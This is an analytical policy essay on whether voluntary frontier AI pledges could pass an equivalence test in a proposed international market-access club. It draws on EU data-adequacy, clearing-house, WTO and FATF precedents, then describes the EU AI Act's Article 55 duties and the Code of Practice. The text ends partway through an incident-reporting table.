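# Whether voluntary frontier AI commitments can count as a comparable regulatory regime

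## Why a market-access club would have to judge foreign AI rules

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, official guidance and company practices that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments regulate these models in different ways. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers and lets an authority fine them. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but developers made public promises at the White House in 2023 and around a summit in Seoul in 2024. California's SB 53, a short law from 2025, turns a few promises like these into legal duties for the largest developers.

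Those differences would matter a great deal in the proposed market-access clubs, whose members would trade freely in AI products, or in inputs such as chips, on condition that each member's regime for frontier developers met a common standard. "Regime" here means everything that governs those developers in a country, including rules, promises, authorities, penalties and actual practice. Countries outside the club would get less access, or none. Someone would have to decide whether a country that relies on promises has a regime comparable to that of a country with binding law. The procedure for deciding this is called an equivalence test.

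No such club exists, and no government runs an equivalence test for frontier AI, so any verdict on whether a country would pass is a prediction.

### Models whose risks cross borders

Definitions of a frontier model differ. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI as models that are trained on broad data at scale, useful across many tasks, and capable enough to threaten public safety. Regulators cannot easily apply the last condition in advance, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Lawmakers therefore tend to use training computation as a proxy, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defends this proxy, arguing that waiting for proof of a capability is too risky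 when the model could do serious harm or be stolen.

Trager and colleagues offered 10^24 FLOP of training compute as an example of a licensing threshold. The AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, and Belfield treats 10^26 as the emerging standard. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the AI Act's threshold but below 10^26. Two governments could therefore both announce that they regulate frontier AI while binding different sets of companies.

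A country with excellent rules can still suffer from a model built somewhere else. A model on a server in one country can answer users in others. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are a digital file, and anyone who steals the file has an exact copy. Trager and colleagues add that criminals could release a biological or chemical agent far from where an AI system helped to design it, and could aim AI-written phishing messages at people anywhere. They also expect spillover in public opinion. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima changed how people in many countries saw nuclear power, and one conspicuous AI disaster could similarly change how they see AI firms that had nothing to do with it.

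### What a developer gains under weaker rules

Developers that test a model before release, secure it against theft, and hold it back if the tests go badly spend more and ship later than developers that don't. A developer can avoid this expense and delay through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or structuring an activity so that it falls under weaker rules. Governments can encourage this. If each one thinks that lax rules will give its own firms an edge, the result is what Trager and colleagues call a race to the bottom on regulatory standards.

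It is less clear how much of this happens. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which a government sets rules, companies comply or evade, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may eventually leave the market. Most of their concrete cases involve companies leaving a market or holding back products. Google and Meta pulled out of China over its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple delayed AI launches in Europe. Their example of arbitrage itself is Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, with which the Trump administration dropped several earlier safety measures. They call the order a possible invitation to shift operations to the United States, but that does not show that companies have moved.

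There are also reasons to doubt that frontier developers would move in the other direction. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could easily stop such a company from going abroad with existing export controls. Companies also have an interest in making relocation sound likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight, but argues that the supposed havens are stricter than their reputation. It gives the example of Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators finished a mandatory security assessment.

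A developer is more likely to stay in a permissive country where it already works than to move to one without AI rules. It can train its models under the permissive country's rules and sell the results over the internet to people in stricter countries. Strict countries can extend their own law to foreign sellers, as the EU's AI Act does, but *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points to gaps in that approach. For example, if a person abroad uses an AI system's output to make a decision that takes effect in Europe, it is arguable whether anyone in the EU is using that output.

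*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of UK policy, warns that companies might leave the British market rather than meet unfamiliar requirements, but would be more likely to adapt to EU rules because the EU market is larger. Countries with modest markets that want strict rules therefore have a reason to act as a group.

### How the club would work

Trager and colleagues give the most detailed version of the idea. In their scheme, a group of states first sets up an International AI Organization (IAIO) and agrees on minimum standards for overseeing frontier developers. They suggest, for example, that each country license the development and release of models above a compute threshold, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm, which would make it hard to train a large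 model without the regulator knowing.

The IAIO would then certify countries rather than firms or models. Its examiners would ask whether a country had written the standards into its law and whether its authorities could reliably enforce them. They would probably also look at outcomes, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it evaluates countries' controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues favor certifying countries because inspectors who got close enough to a leading laboratory to judge its safety would also learn its technical secrets, and governments would not want an international body, or rival states with staff inside it, to have them. The home regulator would therefore inspect the laboratories, and the IAIO would examine the regulator. Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign country oversees its airlines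 to international standards, and can bar those airlines from flying to the United States if it does not.

The certificate has force because members would bar imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries. On the strictest reading, even a machine part would be barred if its designers had used a model trained in an uncertified country. Members could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to such countries. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, their short summary of the scheme, Trager, Kreps and Harack say that a country could fail certification either because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them.

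A stronger version makes trade barriers a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. International agreements are usually hard to enforce because punishing a violator burdens the member that does it, and every member hopes another will. Here punishment is the default, and a government has to make a political effort to avoid it. This version would be harder to launch and somewhat fragile afterwards, because the departure of one or two large markets could set off a chain of exits.

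Trager and colleagues would like the IAIO to be global eventually, but discuss a small club of aligned countries as a variant. The club would be quicker to set up, and its members would trust each other with more information. But countries outside it would see it as less legitimate and have less reason to follow its standards.

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would rely mainly on restricting chip exports. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states that fail to comply with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states without a certified regime for frontier AI could not import state-of-the-art AI chips in large quantities. Chips suit this purpose better than software because they are physical objects and a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan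 and South Korea control the key production steps. They also become outdated quickly, so a country could not escape the restriction by stockpiling them. Belfield expects members to want the arrangement because, having regulated their own developers, they would not tolerate a "compute haven", the AI counterpart of a tax haven, and would see no point in supplying it.

Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks. The agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that use less computation. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the hierarchy, and China might treat the scheme as hostile. The plan also depends on frontier progress continuing to require enormous amounts of computing power.

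Politicians have begun to adopt parts of the idea. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), that would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training AI at scale, to any country without "statutes or regulations that are comparable" to a list of future American laws. Voluntary commitments would not count, since a company's promise is neither a statute nor a regulation. The EU might also fail the test, because the listed laws include government approval of AI products before release, which the AI Act does not generally require for frontier models, as well as protections for workers and communities near data centres. The bill does not define "comparable" or set out a procedure for deciding whether a country's laws qualify.

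Other versions would rest on trust between governments. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported on June talks about letting a limited number of partners use American frontier models. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share advanced chips with trusted partners. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises that plan for leaving universal participation to a distant future.

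### What each mistake would cost

A market-access club would have to judge foreign AI rules because it could learn too little by inspecting products at its border. A finished frontier model shows little about how its developer tested it, who could have stolen it, or what the developer would do if it turned out to be dangerous. Products that contain AI are even harder to inspect. Trager and colleagues remark that global supply chains can make them nearly inscrutable to a regulator who cannot rely on the standards of regulators elsewhere. The club also could not require identical laws, because countries would refuse, and Trager and colleagues deliberately leave governments free to choose their own mechanisms. It would therefore have to decide whether different arrangements do the same job. Whatever criteria it uses, from who is bound to what happens in practice, it will sometimes get the answer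 wrong.

Approving a weak regime and rejecting a sound one both do harm. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an essay on getting governments to join an AI agreement, starts from the condition that joining must be better for a country than staying outside. In the simplest case, a country joins if V − C, the value of membership minus the cost of keeping the rules, is more than it would get on its own. If the examiners pass a weak regime, that country gets V while avoiding most of C, which is a form of arbitrage. Members that did bear C will notice, and their developers will ask their own governments for the same relief. If the examiners reject a sound regime, the country has borne C without getting V. Its cheapest response may be to drop the rules, which leaves everyone less safe than before the test.

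Wrongly rejecting a foreign regime also splits the market, so developers must build separate versions of a model or give up some customers. Lancieri and colleagues expect the lost economies of scale to be serious. The underlying article, Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), treats the choice between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation as the central trade-off, and suggests it may push like-minded countries into clubs. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) goes further, arguing that a fragmented Western market gives Chinese firms an advantage. Much of ITIF's complaint concerns European competition law, so it is weak evidence about safety rules, but the mechanism is the same.

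A rejected country may also retaliate, and the countries best placed to do so are the ones whose loss would hurt a club most. The United States has great influence over who gets advanced chips, and the G7 talks concerned access to American models. Members of a European-led club that refused to recognise the American regime could be dropped from the list of trusted partners. Trade law adds another risk. Trager and colleagues think that such import and export restrictions are lawful on their face, because trade agreements allow measures to protect safety and life, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A club that failed one country and passed another with much the same rules would weaken its legal defence.

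The carbon border charge that the EU began to apply in 2026 is a partial parallel. Chatham House sees such charges as necessary to protect countries with climate policies from unfair competition, but warns that inflexible use at the start could keep several developing economies from joining. The parallel is limited because carbon can be measured in tonnes, while the strength of AI rules has no such unit. If a club wrongly rejects a country's AI rules, that government will complain quickly, but if it wrongly accepts a weak regime, the mistake may go unnoticed until a developer there has an accident.

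### Law, promises and the narrow statute

Three kinds of regime are hard cases for such a test. The AI Act is the benchmark among binding laws because its duties apply whether or not a developer agrees to them, and an authority can enforce them. The White House and Seoul commitments are public pledges that no law required. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies stating which levels of risk they would treat as severe and what they would do at those levels. SB 53 makes some pledges of this sort compulsory, but only for a small number of developers and only within one American state, which raises the question of whether a state's law can qualify its country for a certificate.

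The question also arises outside the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that a cluster of Asia-Pacific governments, including Japan and Singapore, relies mainly on non-binding guidance and voluntary tools. These two countries differ as much from South Korea, which has passed a framework act, as either approach differs from the EU's. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with mandatory duties. A club that required statutes might therefore exclude Japan and admit countries with far smaller AI industries.

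These regimes differ more in legal form than in content. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, identifies four recurring measures for frontier developers and observes that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what companies already do. If developers' duties look much alike on paper in EU rules, California rules and the companies' own policies, an examiner has to look harder at who can compel a developer to carry them out.

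## What an equivalence test asks of a foreign regime

Governments have ways of deciding whether another country's rules are good enough to rely on. The EU does this for personal data and clearing houses, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does it for its members' controls on money laundering. World Trade Organization (WTO) law limits how any importing country may do it. Nobody designed these tests for AI, but a club for frontier AI would probably borrow from them because each has been applied to real cases for years.

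An imaginary country helps show how each test would treat pledges. Every frontier developer there has publicly promised to test its models for severe risks, protect their weights from theft and hold back any model that fails, and every developer keeps its promises. But no law requires any of this, no authority checks it, and a developer that changed its mind could publish a new policy. Unlike real countries, this one has only one weakness, which is that nobody could force the developers to do what they do.

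### Personal data

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the Union. Under the Data Protection Directive of 1995, data could flow freely only to a country that ensured "an adequate level of protection". The European Commission, the EU's executive, could find that a whole country met this standard based on its domestic law or its international commitments. The directive did not define "adequate". The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the adequacy requirement.

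The working definition comes from *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to servers in the United States, where neither law nor practice protected it from the intelligence agencies. Facebook relied on a European Commission decision that approved Safe Harbor, a scheme in which American companies certified their own compliance with privacy principles. The Court declared that decision invalid.

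The Court held that a foreign country need not protect data identically, but that its protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Otherwise companies could get around EU law by sending data abroad for processing, a form of regulatory arbitrage. The foreign country's legal order must ensure this level of protection. It may use different means from the EU's, but those means must "prove, in practice, effective". The Commission therefore has to examine both the content of the foreign rules and the practice designed to make companies comply. It must also check that its finding still holds, both periodically and whenever evidence raises a doubt.

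The imaginary country would very likely fail this test. The directive let the Commission take into account "professional rules and security measures which are complied with" abroad, so an examiner could note that the developers keep their promises. But the finding had to rest on domestic law or international commitments, and a company's policy is neither. The Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor decision without examining what the privacy principles contained, because the Commission had never found that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection through its law or its international commitments.

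The Court accepted that a country may use voluntary self-certification, but said that the reliability of such a system depends on "effective detection and supervision mechanisms" that make it possible to identify and punish breaches in practice. The imaginary country has no such mechanisms.

There are two reasons for caution in applying *Schrems* to AI. First, Tzanou, in *European Union Regulation of Transatlantic Data Transfers and Online Surveillance*, reads the judgment mainly as a ruling on surveillance: US authorities could access the transferred data and use it beyond what was strictly necessary. On that reading, the problem was state power, so the judgment is a weaker guide to cases where companies break their promises. Second, the Court said that its review should be strict, and the Commission's discretion reduced, because a fundamental right was at stake for a large number of people.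 An AI club built on security or trade interests might leave its examiners more discretion.

### Clearing houses

A clearing house, or central counterparty, stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and covers the loss if one of them defaults. If a large clearing house fails, the damage could spread through the financial system. A foreign clearing house can therefore serve EU banks and trading venues only if the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) recognises it, and ESMA may do so only after the European Commission has found the home country's regime equivalent to the EU's.

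The conditions are in Article 25(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called EMIR. The foreign regime must ensure that clearing houses comply with "legally binding requirements which are equivalent" to the EU's. The clearing houses must be under "effective supervision and enforcement" on an ongoing basis. The country must also reciprocate by having an effective equivalent system for recognising foreign clearing houses. The Commission "may" find a regime equivalent if it meets all these conditions, but is not obliged to.

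The European Commission uses much the same formula elsewhere in finance. In a 2022 decision included in its *EMIR equivalence decisions* (2023), it found that securities exchanges registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission comply with equivalent binding requirements and are under effective supervision and enforcement.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025) applies the conditions for equivalence to a hard case, British clearing houses. Equivalence there means that the "substantive outcome" of the foreign arrangements matches that of the EU's. The examiner must compare the binding rules and also ask whether British clearing houses expose EU firms to more risk than EU clearing houses could. Britain passed the comparison of rules easily because it had copied EMIR into its own law when it left the EU. It passed on supervision because the Bank of England continued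 to supervise the clearing houses as before.

The reciprocity condition was less clearly met. Britain had suspended key parts of its recognition system for at least three years, and the Bank of England had wide discretion to withdraw the temporary recognition it gave to foreign clearing houses. The European Commission acknowledged the legal uncertainty but treated the condition as fulfilled "at this point in time".

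According to the same decision, more than 90 per cent of centrally cleared euro interest rate derivatives went through a single British clearing house. The Commission had worried since Brexit about the effects of cutting that clearing house off abruptly, which may be why it was willing to be flexible. *The European Commission's Equivalence Decisions for Third‑Country Central Counterparties* (De Houwer and De Smet, 2025) treats such decisions as a matter of both financial stability and politics. An AI club whose members depended on American models or chips would be under similar pressure, and its examiners might find reasons to overlook a weakness in the American regime.

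Even so, the imaginary country would fail the test because it has no "legally binding requirements". Its best argument would be that its developers behave as well as any in the club and so expose nobody to extra risk, but under EMIR good behaviour cannot make up for missing law. ESMA also needs cooperation arrangements with the foreign authority, covering the exchange of information, prompt warnings about breaches and, where appropriate, joint work on inspections. The imaginary country has no authority in charge of frontier developers, so it would have nobody to sign such arrangements.

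There is a separate dispute over how closely the content of the rules must match. EU law allows ESMA to accept that a systemically important foreign clearing house meets EU requirements by following its home rules, an arrangement called comparable compliance. The European Commission recorded that many stakeholders objected to comparing the rules requirement by requirement. They feared that foreign rules with the same outcome as EMIR could fail because they were unlikely to be identical. In the preamble to the resulting regulation, the Commission explains that ESMA should make a "detailed assessment" but might also consider the recommendations of international bodies of central banks and securities regulators. AI has less of an agreed international benchmark, so regulators would be more tempted to compare line by line.

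### Trade law

Article 2.7 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting each other's technical regulations as equivalent. This applies even where the foreign rules differ from a member's own, so long as the member is satisfied that they adequately fulfil the same objectives. The duty is light, since a government only has to consider the matter and decides for itself whether it is satisfied. Countries still repeat the formula in new treaties. The UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7*, part of the trade agreement the two countries signed in 2025, has almost the same wording.

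Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement covers only "technical regulations", which an annex defines as documents on product characteristics, or on related processes and production methods, "with which compliance is mandatory". The article would therefore not require other countries to consider the imaginary country's pledges. The pledges might not even be "standards", which the annex defines as documents from a recognised body with which compliance is not mandatory, since no recognised body approved them. Nothing in Article 2.7 would stop a club from accepting them anyway.

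The TBT Agreement also may not cover much of frontier AI regulation. It deals with goods, and developers mostly offer their best models as online services. A duty to protect model weights from theft is also hard to describe as a characteristic of a product. For a club, Article 2.7 is more useful as a template than as a binding rule.

WTO case law is more informative about what an importing country may demand. The United States bans shrimp imports from countries that it has not certified as protecting sea turtles from trawl nets. American trawlers have to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, then the organisation's highest tribunal, found that the United States was in practice demanding a programme "essentially the same" as its own. This was one reason it ruled the ban discriminatory. The United States revised its guidelines in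 1999, Malaysia brought a new challenge, and the United States won in 2001.

The IATP, an American policy institute, reported at the time that the Appellate Body saw "an important difference" between demanding essentially the same programme and demanding one "comparable in effectiveness". According to the WTO's summary of the case, the new guidelines left other countries "sufficient flexibility". The Americans' serious efforts to negotiate an international agreement on turtles also counted in their favour.

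"Comparable in effectiveness" was narrower than a pure test of results. As the WTO Appellate Body described the guidelines, a country that relied on excluder devices had to require commercial trawlers to use them and make "a credible enforcement effort that includes monitoring for compliance". The country had flexibility over the kind of device. A country whose captains all fitted good devices voluntarily would not have qualified by that route, and neither would the imaginary country where pledges are kept, under a rule copied from the guidelines.

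The ruling suggests that a club can require enforceable rules without breaking trade law, as long as it does not require other countries to copy its own statute. But the Appellate Body never had to decide whether an importer may turn away a country whose industry achieves the same result voluntarily. No WTO ruling on shrimp settles this, so a country whose industry kept its pledges could still argue that refusing it was arbitrary.

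*US – Tuna II*, a dispute between Mexico and the United States, complicates the line between mandatory and voluntary. Shops could lawfully sell tuna without a "dolphin-safe" label, but American law set conditions for using the label, and tuna caught by encircling dolphins with nets, as part of the Mexican fleet did, could not carry it. In 2012 the Appellate Body held that the American measure was a technical regulation even though nobody had to use the label. By the WTO's summary, the reason was that the measure "establishes a single and legally mandated set of requirements" for any statement about the dolphin-safety of tuna.

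Many lawyers think the ruling went too far. *Tuna–Dolphin II*, a legal and economic analysis of it, objects that the law never required tuna to be dolphin-safe in order to be sold, and only ensured that a dolphin-safe claim meant something. One member of the original panel dissented on the same point, and academics have tended to side with the dissent.

The ruling matters for AI only if a country's law fixes what a developer must do before describing a model as, say, "tested for severe risks". That law could count as mandatory even though no developer had to use the phrase. Market pressure alone would not be enough. In the tuna case, the United States argued that retailers' preference for labelled tuna was purely a private choice, but the WTO Appellate Body treated the label as a technical regulation because the state controlled the claim. In the imaginary country, each developer writes its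 own promise in its own words, and the state controls none of it. The case is also an odd one to rely on, because it placed duties on the United States as an importer, whereas a country with pledges would be using it to get those pledges recognised as an exporter.

### Money laundering

FATF's members evaluate each other. Under FATF's *5th Round Methodology* (2022, last amended October 2026), assessors mark technical compliance and effectiveness separately. Technical compliance means having the laws and other instruments that FATF's 40 recommendations call for. Effectiveness means that the system works, which assessors judge in 11 areas. A country's report can therefore show that it has the required laws but that its system works badly.

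FATF's *5th Round Revised Methodology* has an annex on the legal basis of requirements, which is its most useful part for assessing a regime made of pledges. The annex sorts instruments by how far an authority can enforce them. "Law" means legislation, passed by a parliament or through an equivalent process, that imposes mandatory requirements with sanctions. The basic duties in three recommendations, on checking customers' identity, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions, must be set out in law. For everything else, a country may use either law or "enforceable means", which can be regulations, guidelines, instructions or other documents. Guidance that nobody can enforce does not count, even if its advice is good.

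A document needs three things to qualify as enforceable means:

- It must state clear requirements that firms understand as requirements. "Shall" and "must" are enough. "Should" can be enough if both the regulator and the firms show that the actions are required, directly or indirectly, and that firms are taking them. Phrases such as "are encouraged" create a presumption that the document is not mandatory.
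- A competent authority must have issued or approved it.
- There must be sanctions for non-compliance, and they must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". They may stand in a different document if the link is clear.

FATF's assessors also look for satisfactory evidence that authorities have used the sanctions. A regulator may punish a firm under a broader duty, such as the duty to operate in a safe and sound manner, but only if it could punish the specific failure without also proving unrelated ones.

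The imaginary country might meet the condition on language, since "We will not release a model that fails these tests" is clearer than much regulatory guidance. It would fail the other two conditions, because the developers wrote the promises themselves and nobody can punish them for breaking one. An industry association could not fix this, because FATF does not count self-regulatory bodies as competent authorities. It counts independent non-governmental supervisors only if they have statutory powers.

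If firms kept their promises, the imaginary country would get some credit for effectiveness, because FATF's assessors consider how far firms comply with their obligations. But the assessors also consider how well the authorities monitor firms and ensure that they comply, and this country's authorities would do neither. The country would probably get the lowest mark for its legal instruments and a mixed one for effectiveness.

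Still, a government relying on pledges has more reason to study this test than the other three. For most purposes, FATF does not require a statute. A text written by developers might qualify if an authority approved it, attached a sanction and showed that it was willing to use that sanction.

### Whether there is a law, and whether it works

Under a form-based test, an examiner checks whether a country has the right kind of law. Examiners can do this from documents and will usually agree with each other, but a government can pass by copying a statute that it never enforces. An outcome-based test instead requires the same result, by whatever means. It is fairer to countries with unusual systems and harder to pass with an unenforced law. But it requires evidence about results and relies more on the examiner's judgment, which leaves more room for political influence.

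Each of the four tests considers both the form of a foreign regime and its results. *Schrems* requires a legal order that ensures protection, through means that work in practice. EMIR requires binding rules and an equivalent outcome. Article 2.7 applies only to mandatory rules, and equivalence then depends on whether they fulfil the importer's objectives. FATF rates form and effectiveness separately. All four tests allow countries to have different binding rules, but none allows a country to have no binding rules.

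Equivalence tests offer limited evidence about AI because they were developed in fields where most of the countries under examination already had statutes, so there was little reason to consider a country with none. The closest example of a pledge regime assessed under any of these tests is Safe Harbor. The Commission accepted it for fifteen years before the Court intervened, so a political body may well accept a regime that a court would reject.

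Outcomes are also much harder to observe for frontier AI than for clearing houses or fishing nets. An engineer can test how many turtles escape from a net, and the Bank of England can give ESMA figures on a clearing house's margins, default fund and stress tests. Frontier AI rules are mainly meant to prevent disasters that are rare or have never happened, and a country can go years without one through care or luck. Examiners would have to rely on intermediate evidence, such as whether developers ran the tests, what the tests found and whether anyone delayed a release as a result. In a country with only voluntary pledges, most of that evidence would come from the developers themselves.

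### Five criteria for frontier AI

Five criteria, synthesized from the precedents, cover the requirements of the four tests. No government or tribunal has adopted them as a set for AI, and a club might define them differently.

| Criterion | Definition | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which frontier developers and models the regime's requirements reach, compared with those the club's own rules would reach in the same country | *Schrems*, EMIR |
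| Content | What the regime requires, judged by whether a developer that did all of it would achieve the objectives of the club's rules | *Schrems*, TBT Article 2.7, *US – Shrimp* |
| Legal force | Whether a requirement applies without the developer's consent, and continues to apply if the developer changes its mind | EMIR, TBT definitions, FATF |
| Supervision and sanctions | Whether a public authority has the powers and resources to find breaches, and can punish them heavily enough to deter others | EMIR, *Schrems*, *US – Shrimp*, FATF |
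| Results in practice | Whether dated evidence shows that developers do what the regime requires and that this reduces the risk, with a new check at intervals and whenever doubt arises | *Schrems*, EMIR, FATF |

Coverage is the least explicit of the five in the precedents. In *Schrems*, the Court of Justice noted that the Safe Harbor principles applied only to companies that had certified themselves, and that US public authorities did not have to follow them. EMIR requires the clearing houses authorised in a country to comply with binding rules, with no opt-out. Frontier AI has so few developers that one absent company could matter more than all the others. A pledge regime can have complete coverage, as in the imaginary country, but it loses it as soon as one new developer declines to sign.

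A test that requires "essentially equivalent" protection sets a higher standard for a foreign regime's content than one that requires regulations to "adequately fulfil" an objective. Suppose that a club required outside experts to test a model before release, and a foreign law let developers run the tests themselves and publish the results. An examiner who followed Article 2.7 could accept this as adequate. One who followed *Schrems* would have to ask whether the law protected people to essentially the same degree, and might well say no. The similar wording of *US – Shrimp* and *Schrems* can mislead. The United States went wrong in the shrimp case by demanding essentially the same programme, whereas the Court of Justice requires essentially the same level of protection and leaves the means open, so a club can follow both rulings.

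The boundary of legal force is also unclear. The Commission may base an adequacy finding on a country's international commitments, so a treaty could take the place of a statute there, but a treaty binds states, and its obligations would still have to be extended to developers. FATF accepts an enforceable guideline. *US – Tuna II* extends "mandatory" to rules that apply only to those who choose to make a claim. On the definition used here, a scheme that developers may join freely has legal force only to the extent that they cannot drop its duties at will after joining.

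FATF's demand for evidence that authorities have used their sanctions raises a different problem, because laws on frontier AI are new. A strong statute with no record of enforcement might be rated below an older, weaker one. The Commission avoided this problem with Britain because the Bank of England had been supervising clearing houses under the EU's own rules. An AI club would have no such history to rely on, and would have to decide how long a new regulator can go without an enforcement case before that counts against it.

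The timing of rechecks also varies. FATF runs its evaluations in six-year cycles, longer than the time since the White House pledges of 2023. *Schrems* requires periodic checks but sets no interval. The Commission can revoke the British decision at any time, and the decision also has an expiry date. Frontier models and company policies change within months, so a club would need to time its rechecks more like the Commission than like FATF.

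The largest disagreement is over how to combine the criteria. Suppose a club marked each one from 0 to 4 and added up the marks. The imaginary country could get full marks for coverage, content and results, and zero for legal force and for supervision and sanctions, for a total of 12 out of 20. A country with a comprehensive statute, an idle regulator and developers who ignored the law could also get 12, with full marks for coverage, content and legal force and zero for the rest. A pass mark of 12 would admit both. If the club set a minimum for every criterion, as EMIR does with its cumulative conditions, both would fail. FATF would report the marks separately and leave its members to argue about the consequences. The precedents favour setting a minimum for legal force, so a club that wanted to admit a country because its developers kept their pledges would have to write that exception into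 its founding rules.

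## The benchmark: what the EU AI Act requires of frontier developers

The EU AI Act imposes the binding duties that the imaginary country lacked. Most of the Act concerns AI systems with particular uses, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its Article 55 contains the main duties for the most capable ones. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, so it has had that power for only four months.

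### Which models count

The Act's category for frontier models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the category's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Models above 10^23 FLOP count as general-purpose and have lighter duties, which cover transparency and copyright.

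The 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include benchmark results, training data size and the number of business users in the EU. A foreign law that relied only on a compute threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

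Publishing a model's weights does not remove it from the systemic-risk category. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. They replace their leading models so often that this extension now mostly applies to old ones.

### Four short duties

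Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could pose in the EU;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

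The Act is vague about how to carry out these duties. CSET points out that "assess and mitigate" could mean many things in practice. A separate document, the Code of Practice, provides the detail.

### How the Code of Practice works

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary tool with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

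Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties as those that do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must demonstrate compliance "through other means". That is likely to be more work, because each company has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

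Signing the Code is a recognised way for a developer to argue that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. CSET overstates the benefit of signing a little when it calls it a "presumption of conformity", which Article 55 gives to developers who comply with formal European standards.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters of the Code of Practice. Most of them do not build frontier models. The signatories with the largest models are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign, and no large Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list.

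### The safety and security chapter

The chapter requires a developer to write a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses risks and what level of risk it will accept. Before releasing a model in the EU, or updating one significantly, the developer follows the framework's process. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each, it gathers evidence, runs tests, models how harm might occur and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. If a risk exceeds the framework's accepted level, the developer has to reduce it and assess it again. The developer then explains its conclusion in a model report.

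Under the Code, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET still considers the process stricter than industry practice in 2025, because developers must set measurable limits in advance and so cannot relax them just before a launch. But two companies could both follow the Code and accept quite different levels of risk. The public would also have trouble comparing them, since signatories only have to publish summaries of their safety documents in limited circumstances.

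Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or unless they searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable, as few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological capabilities, but it lets a signatory release a new and more capable model that no outsider has evaluated.

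For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
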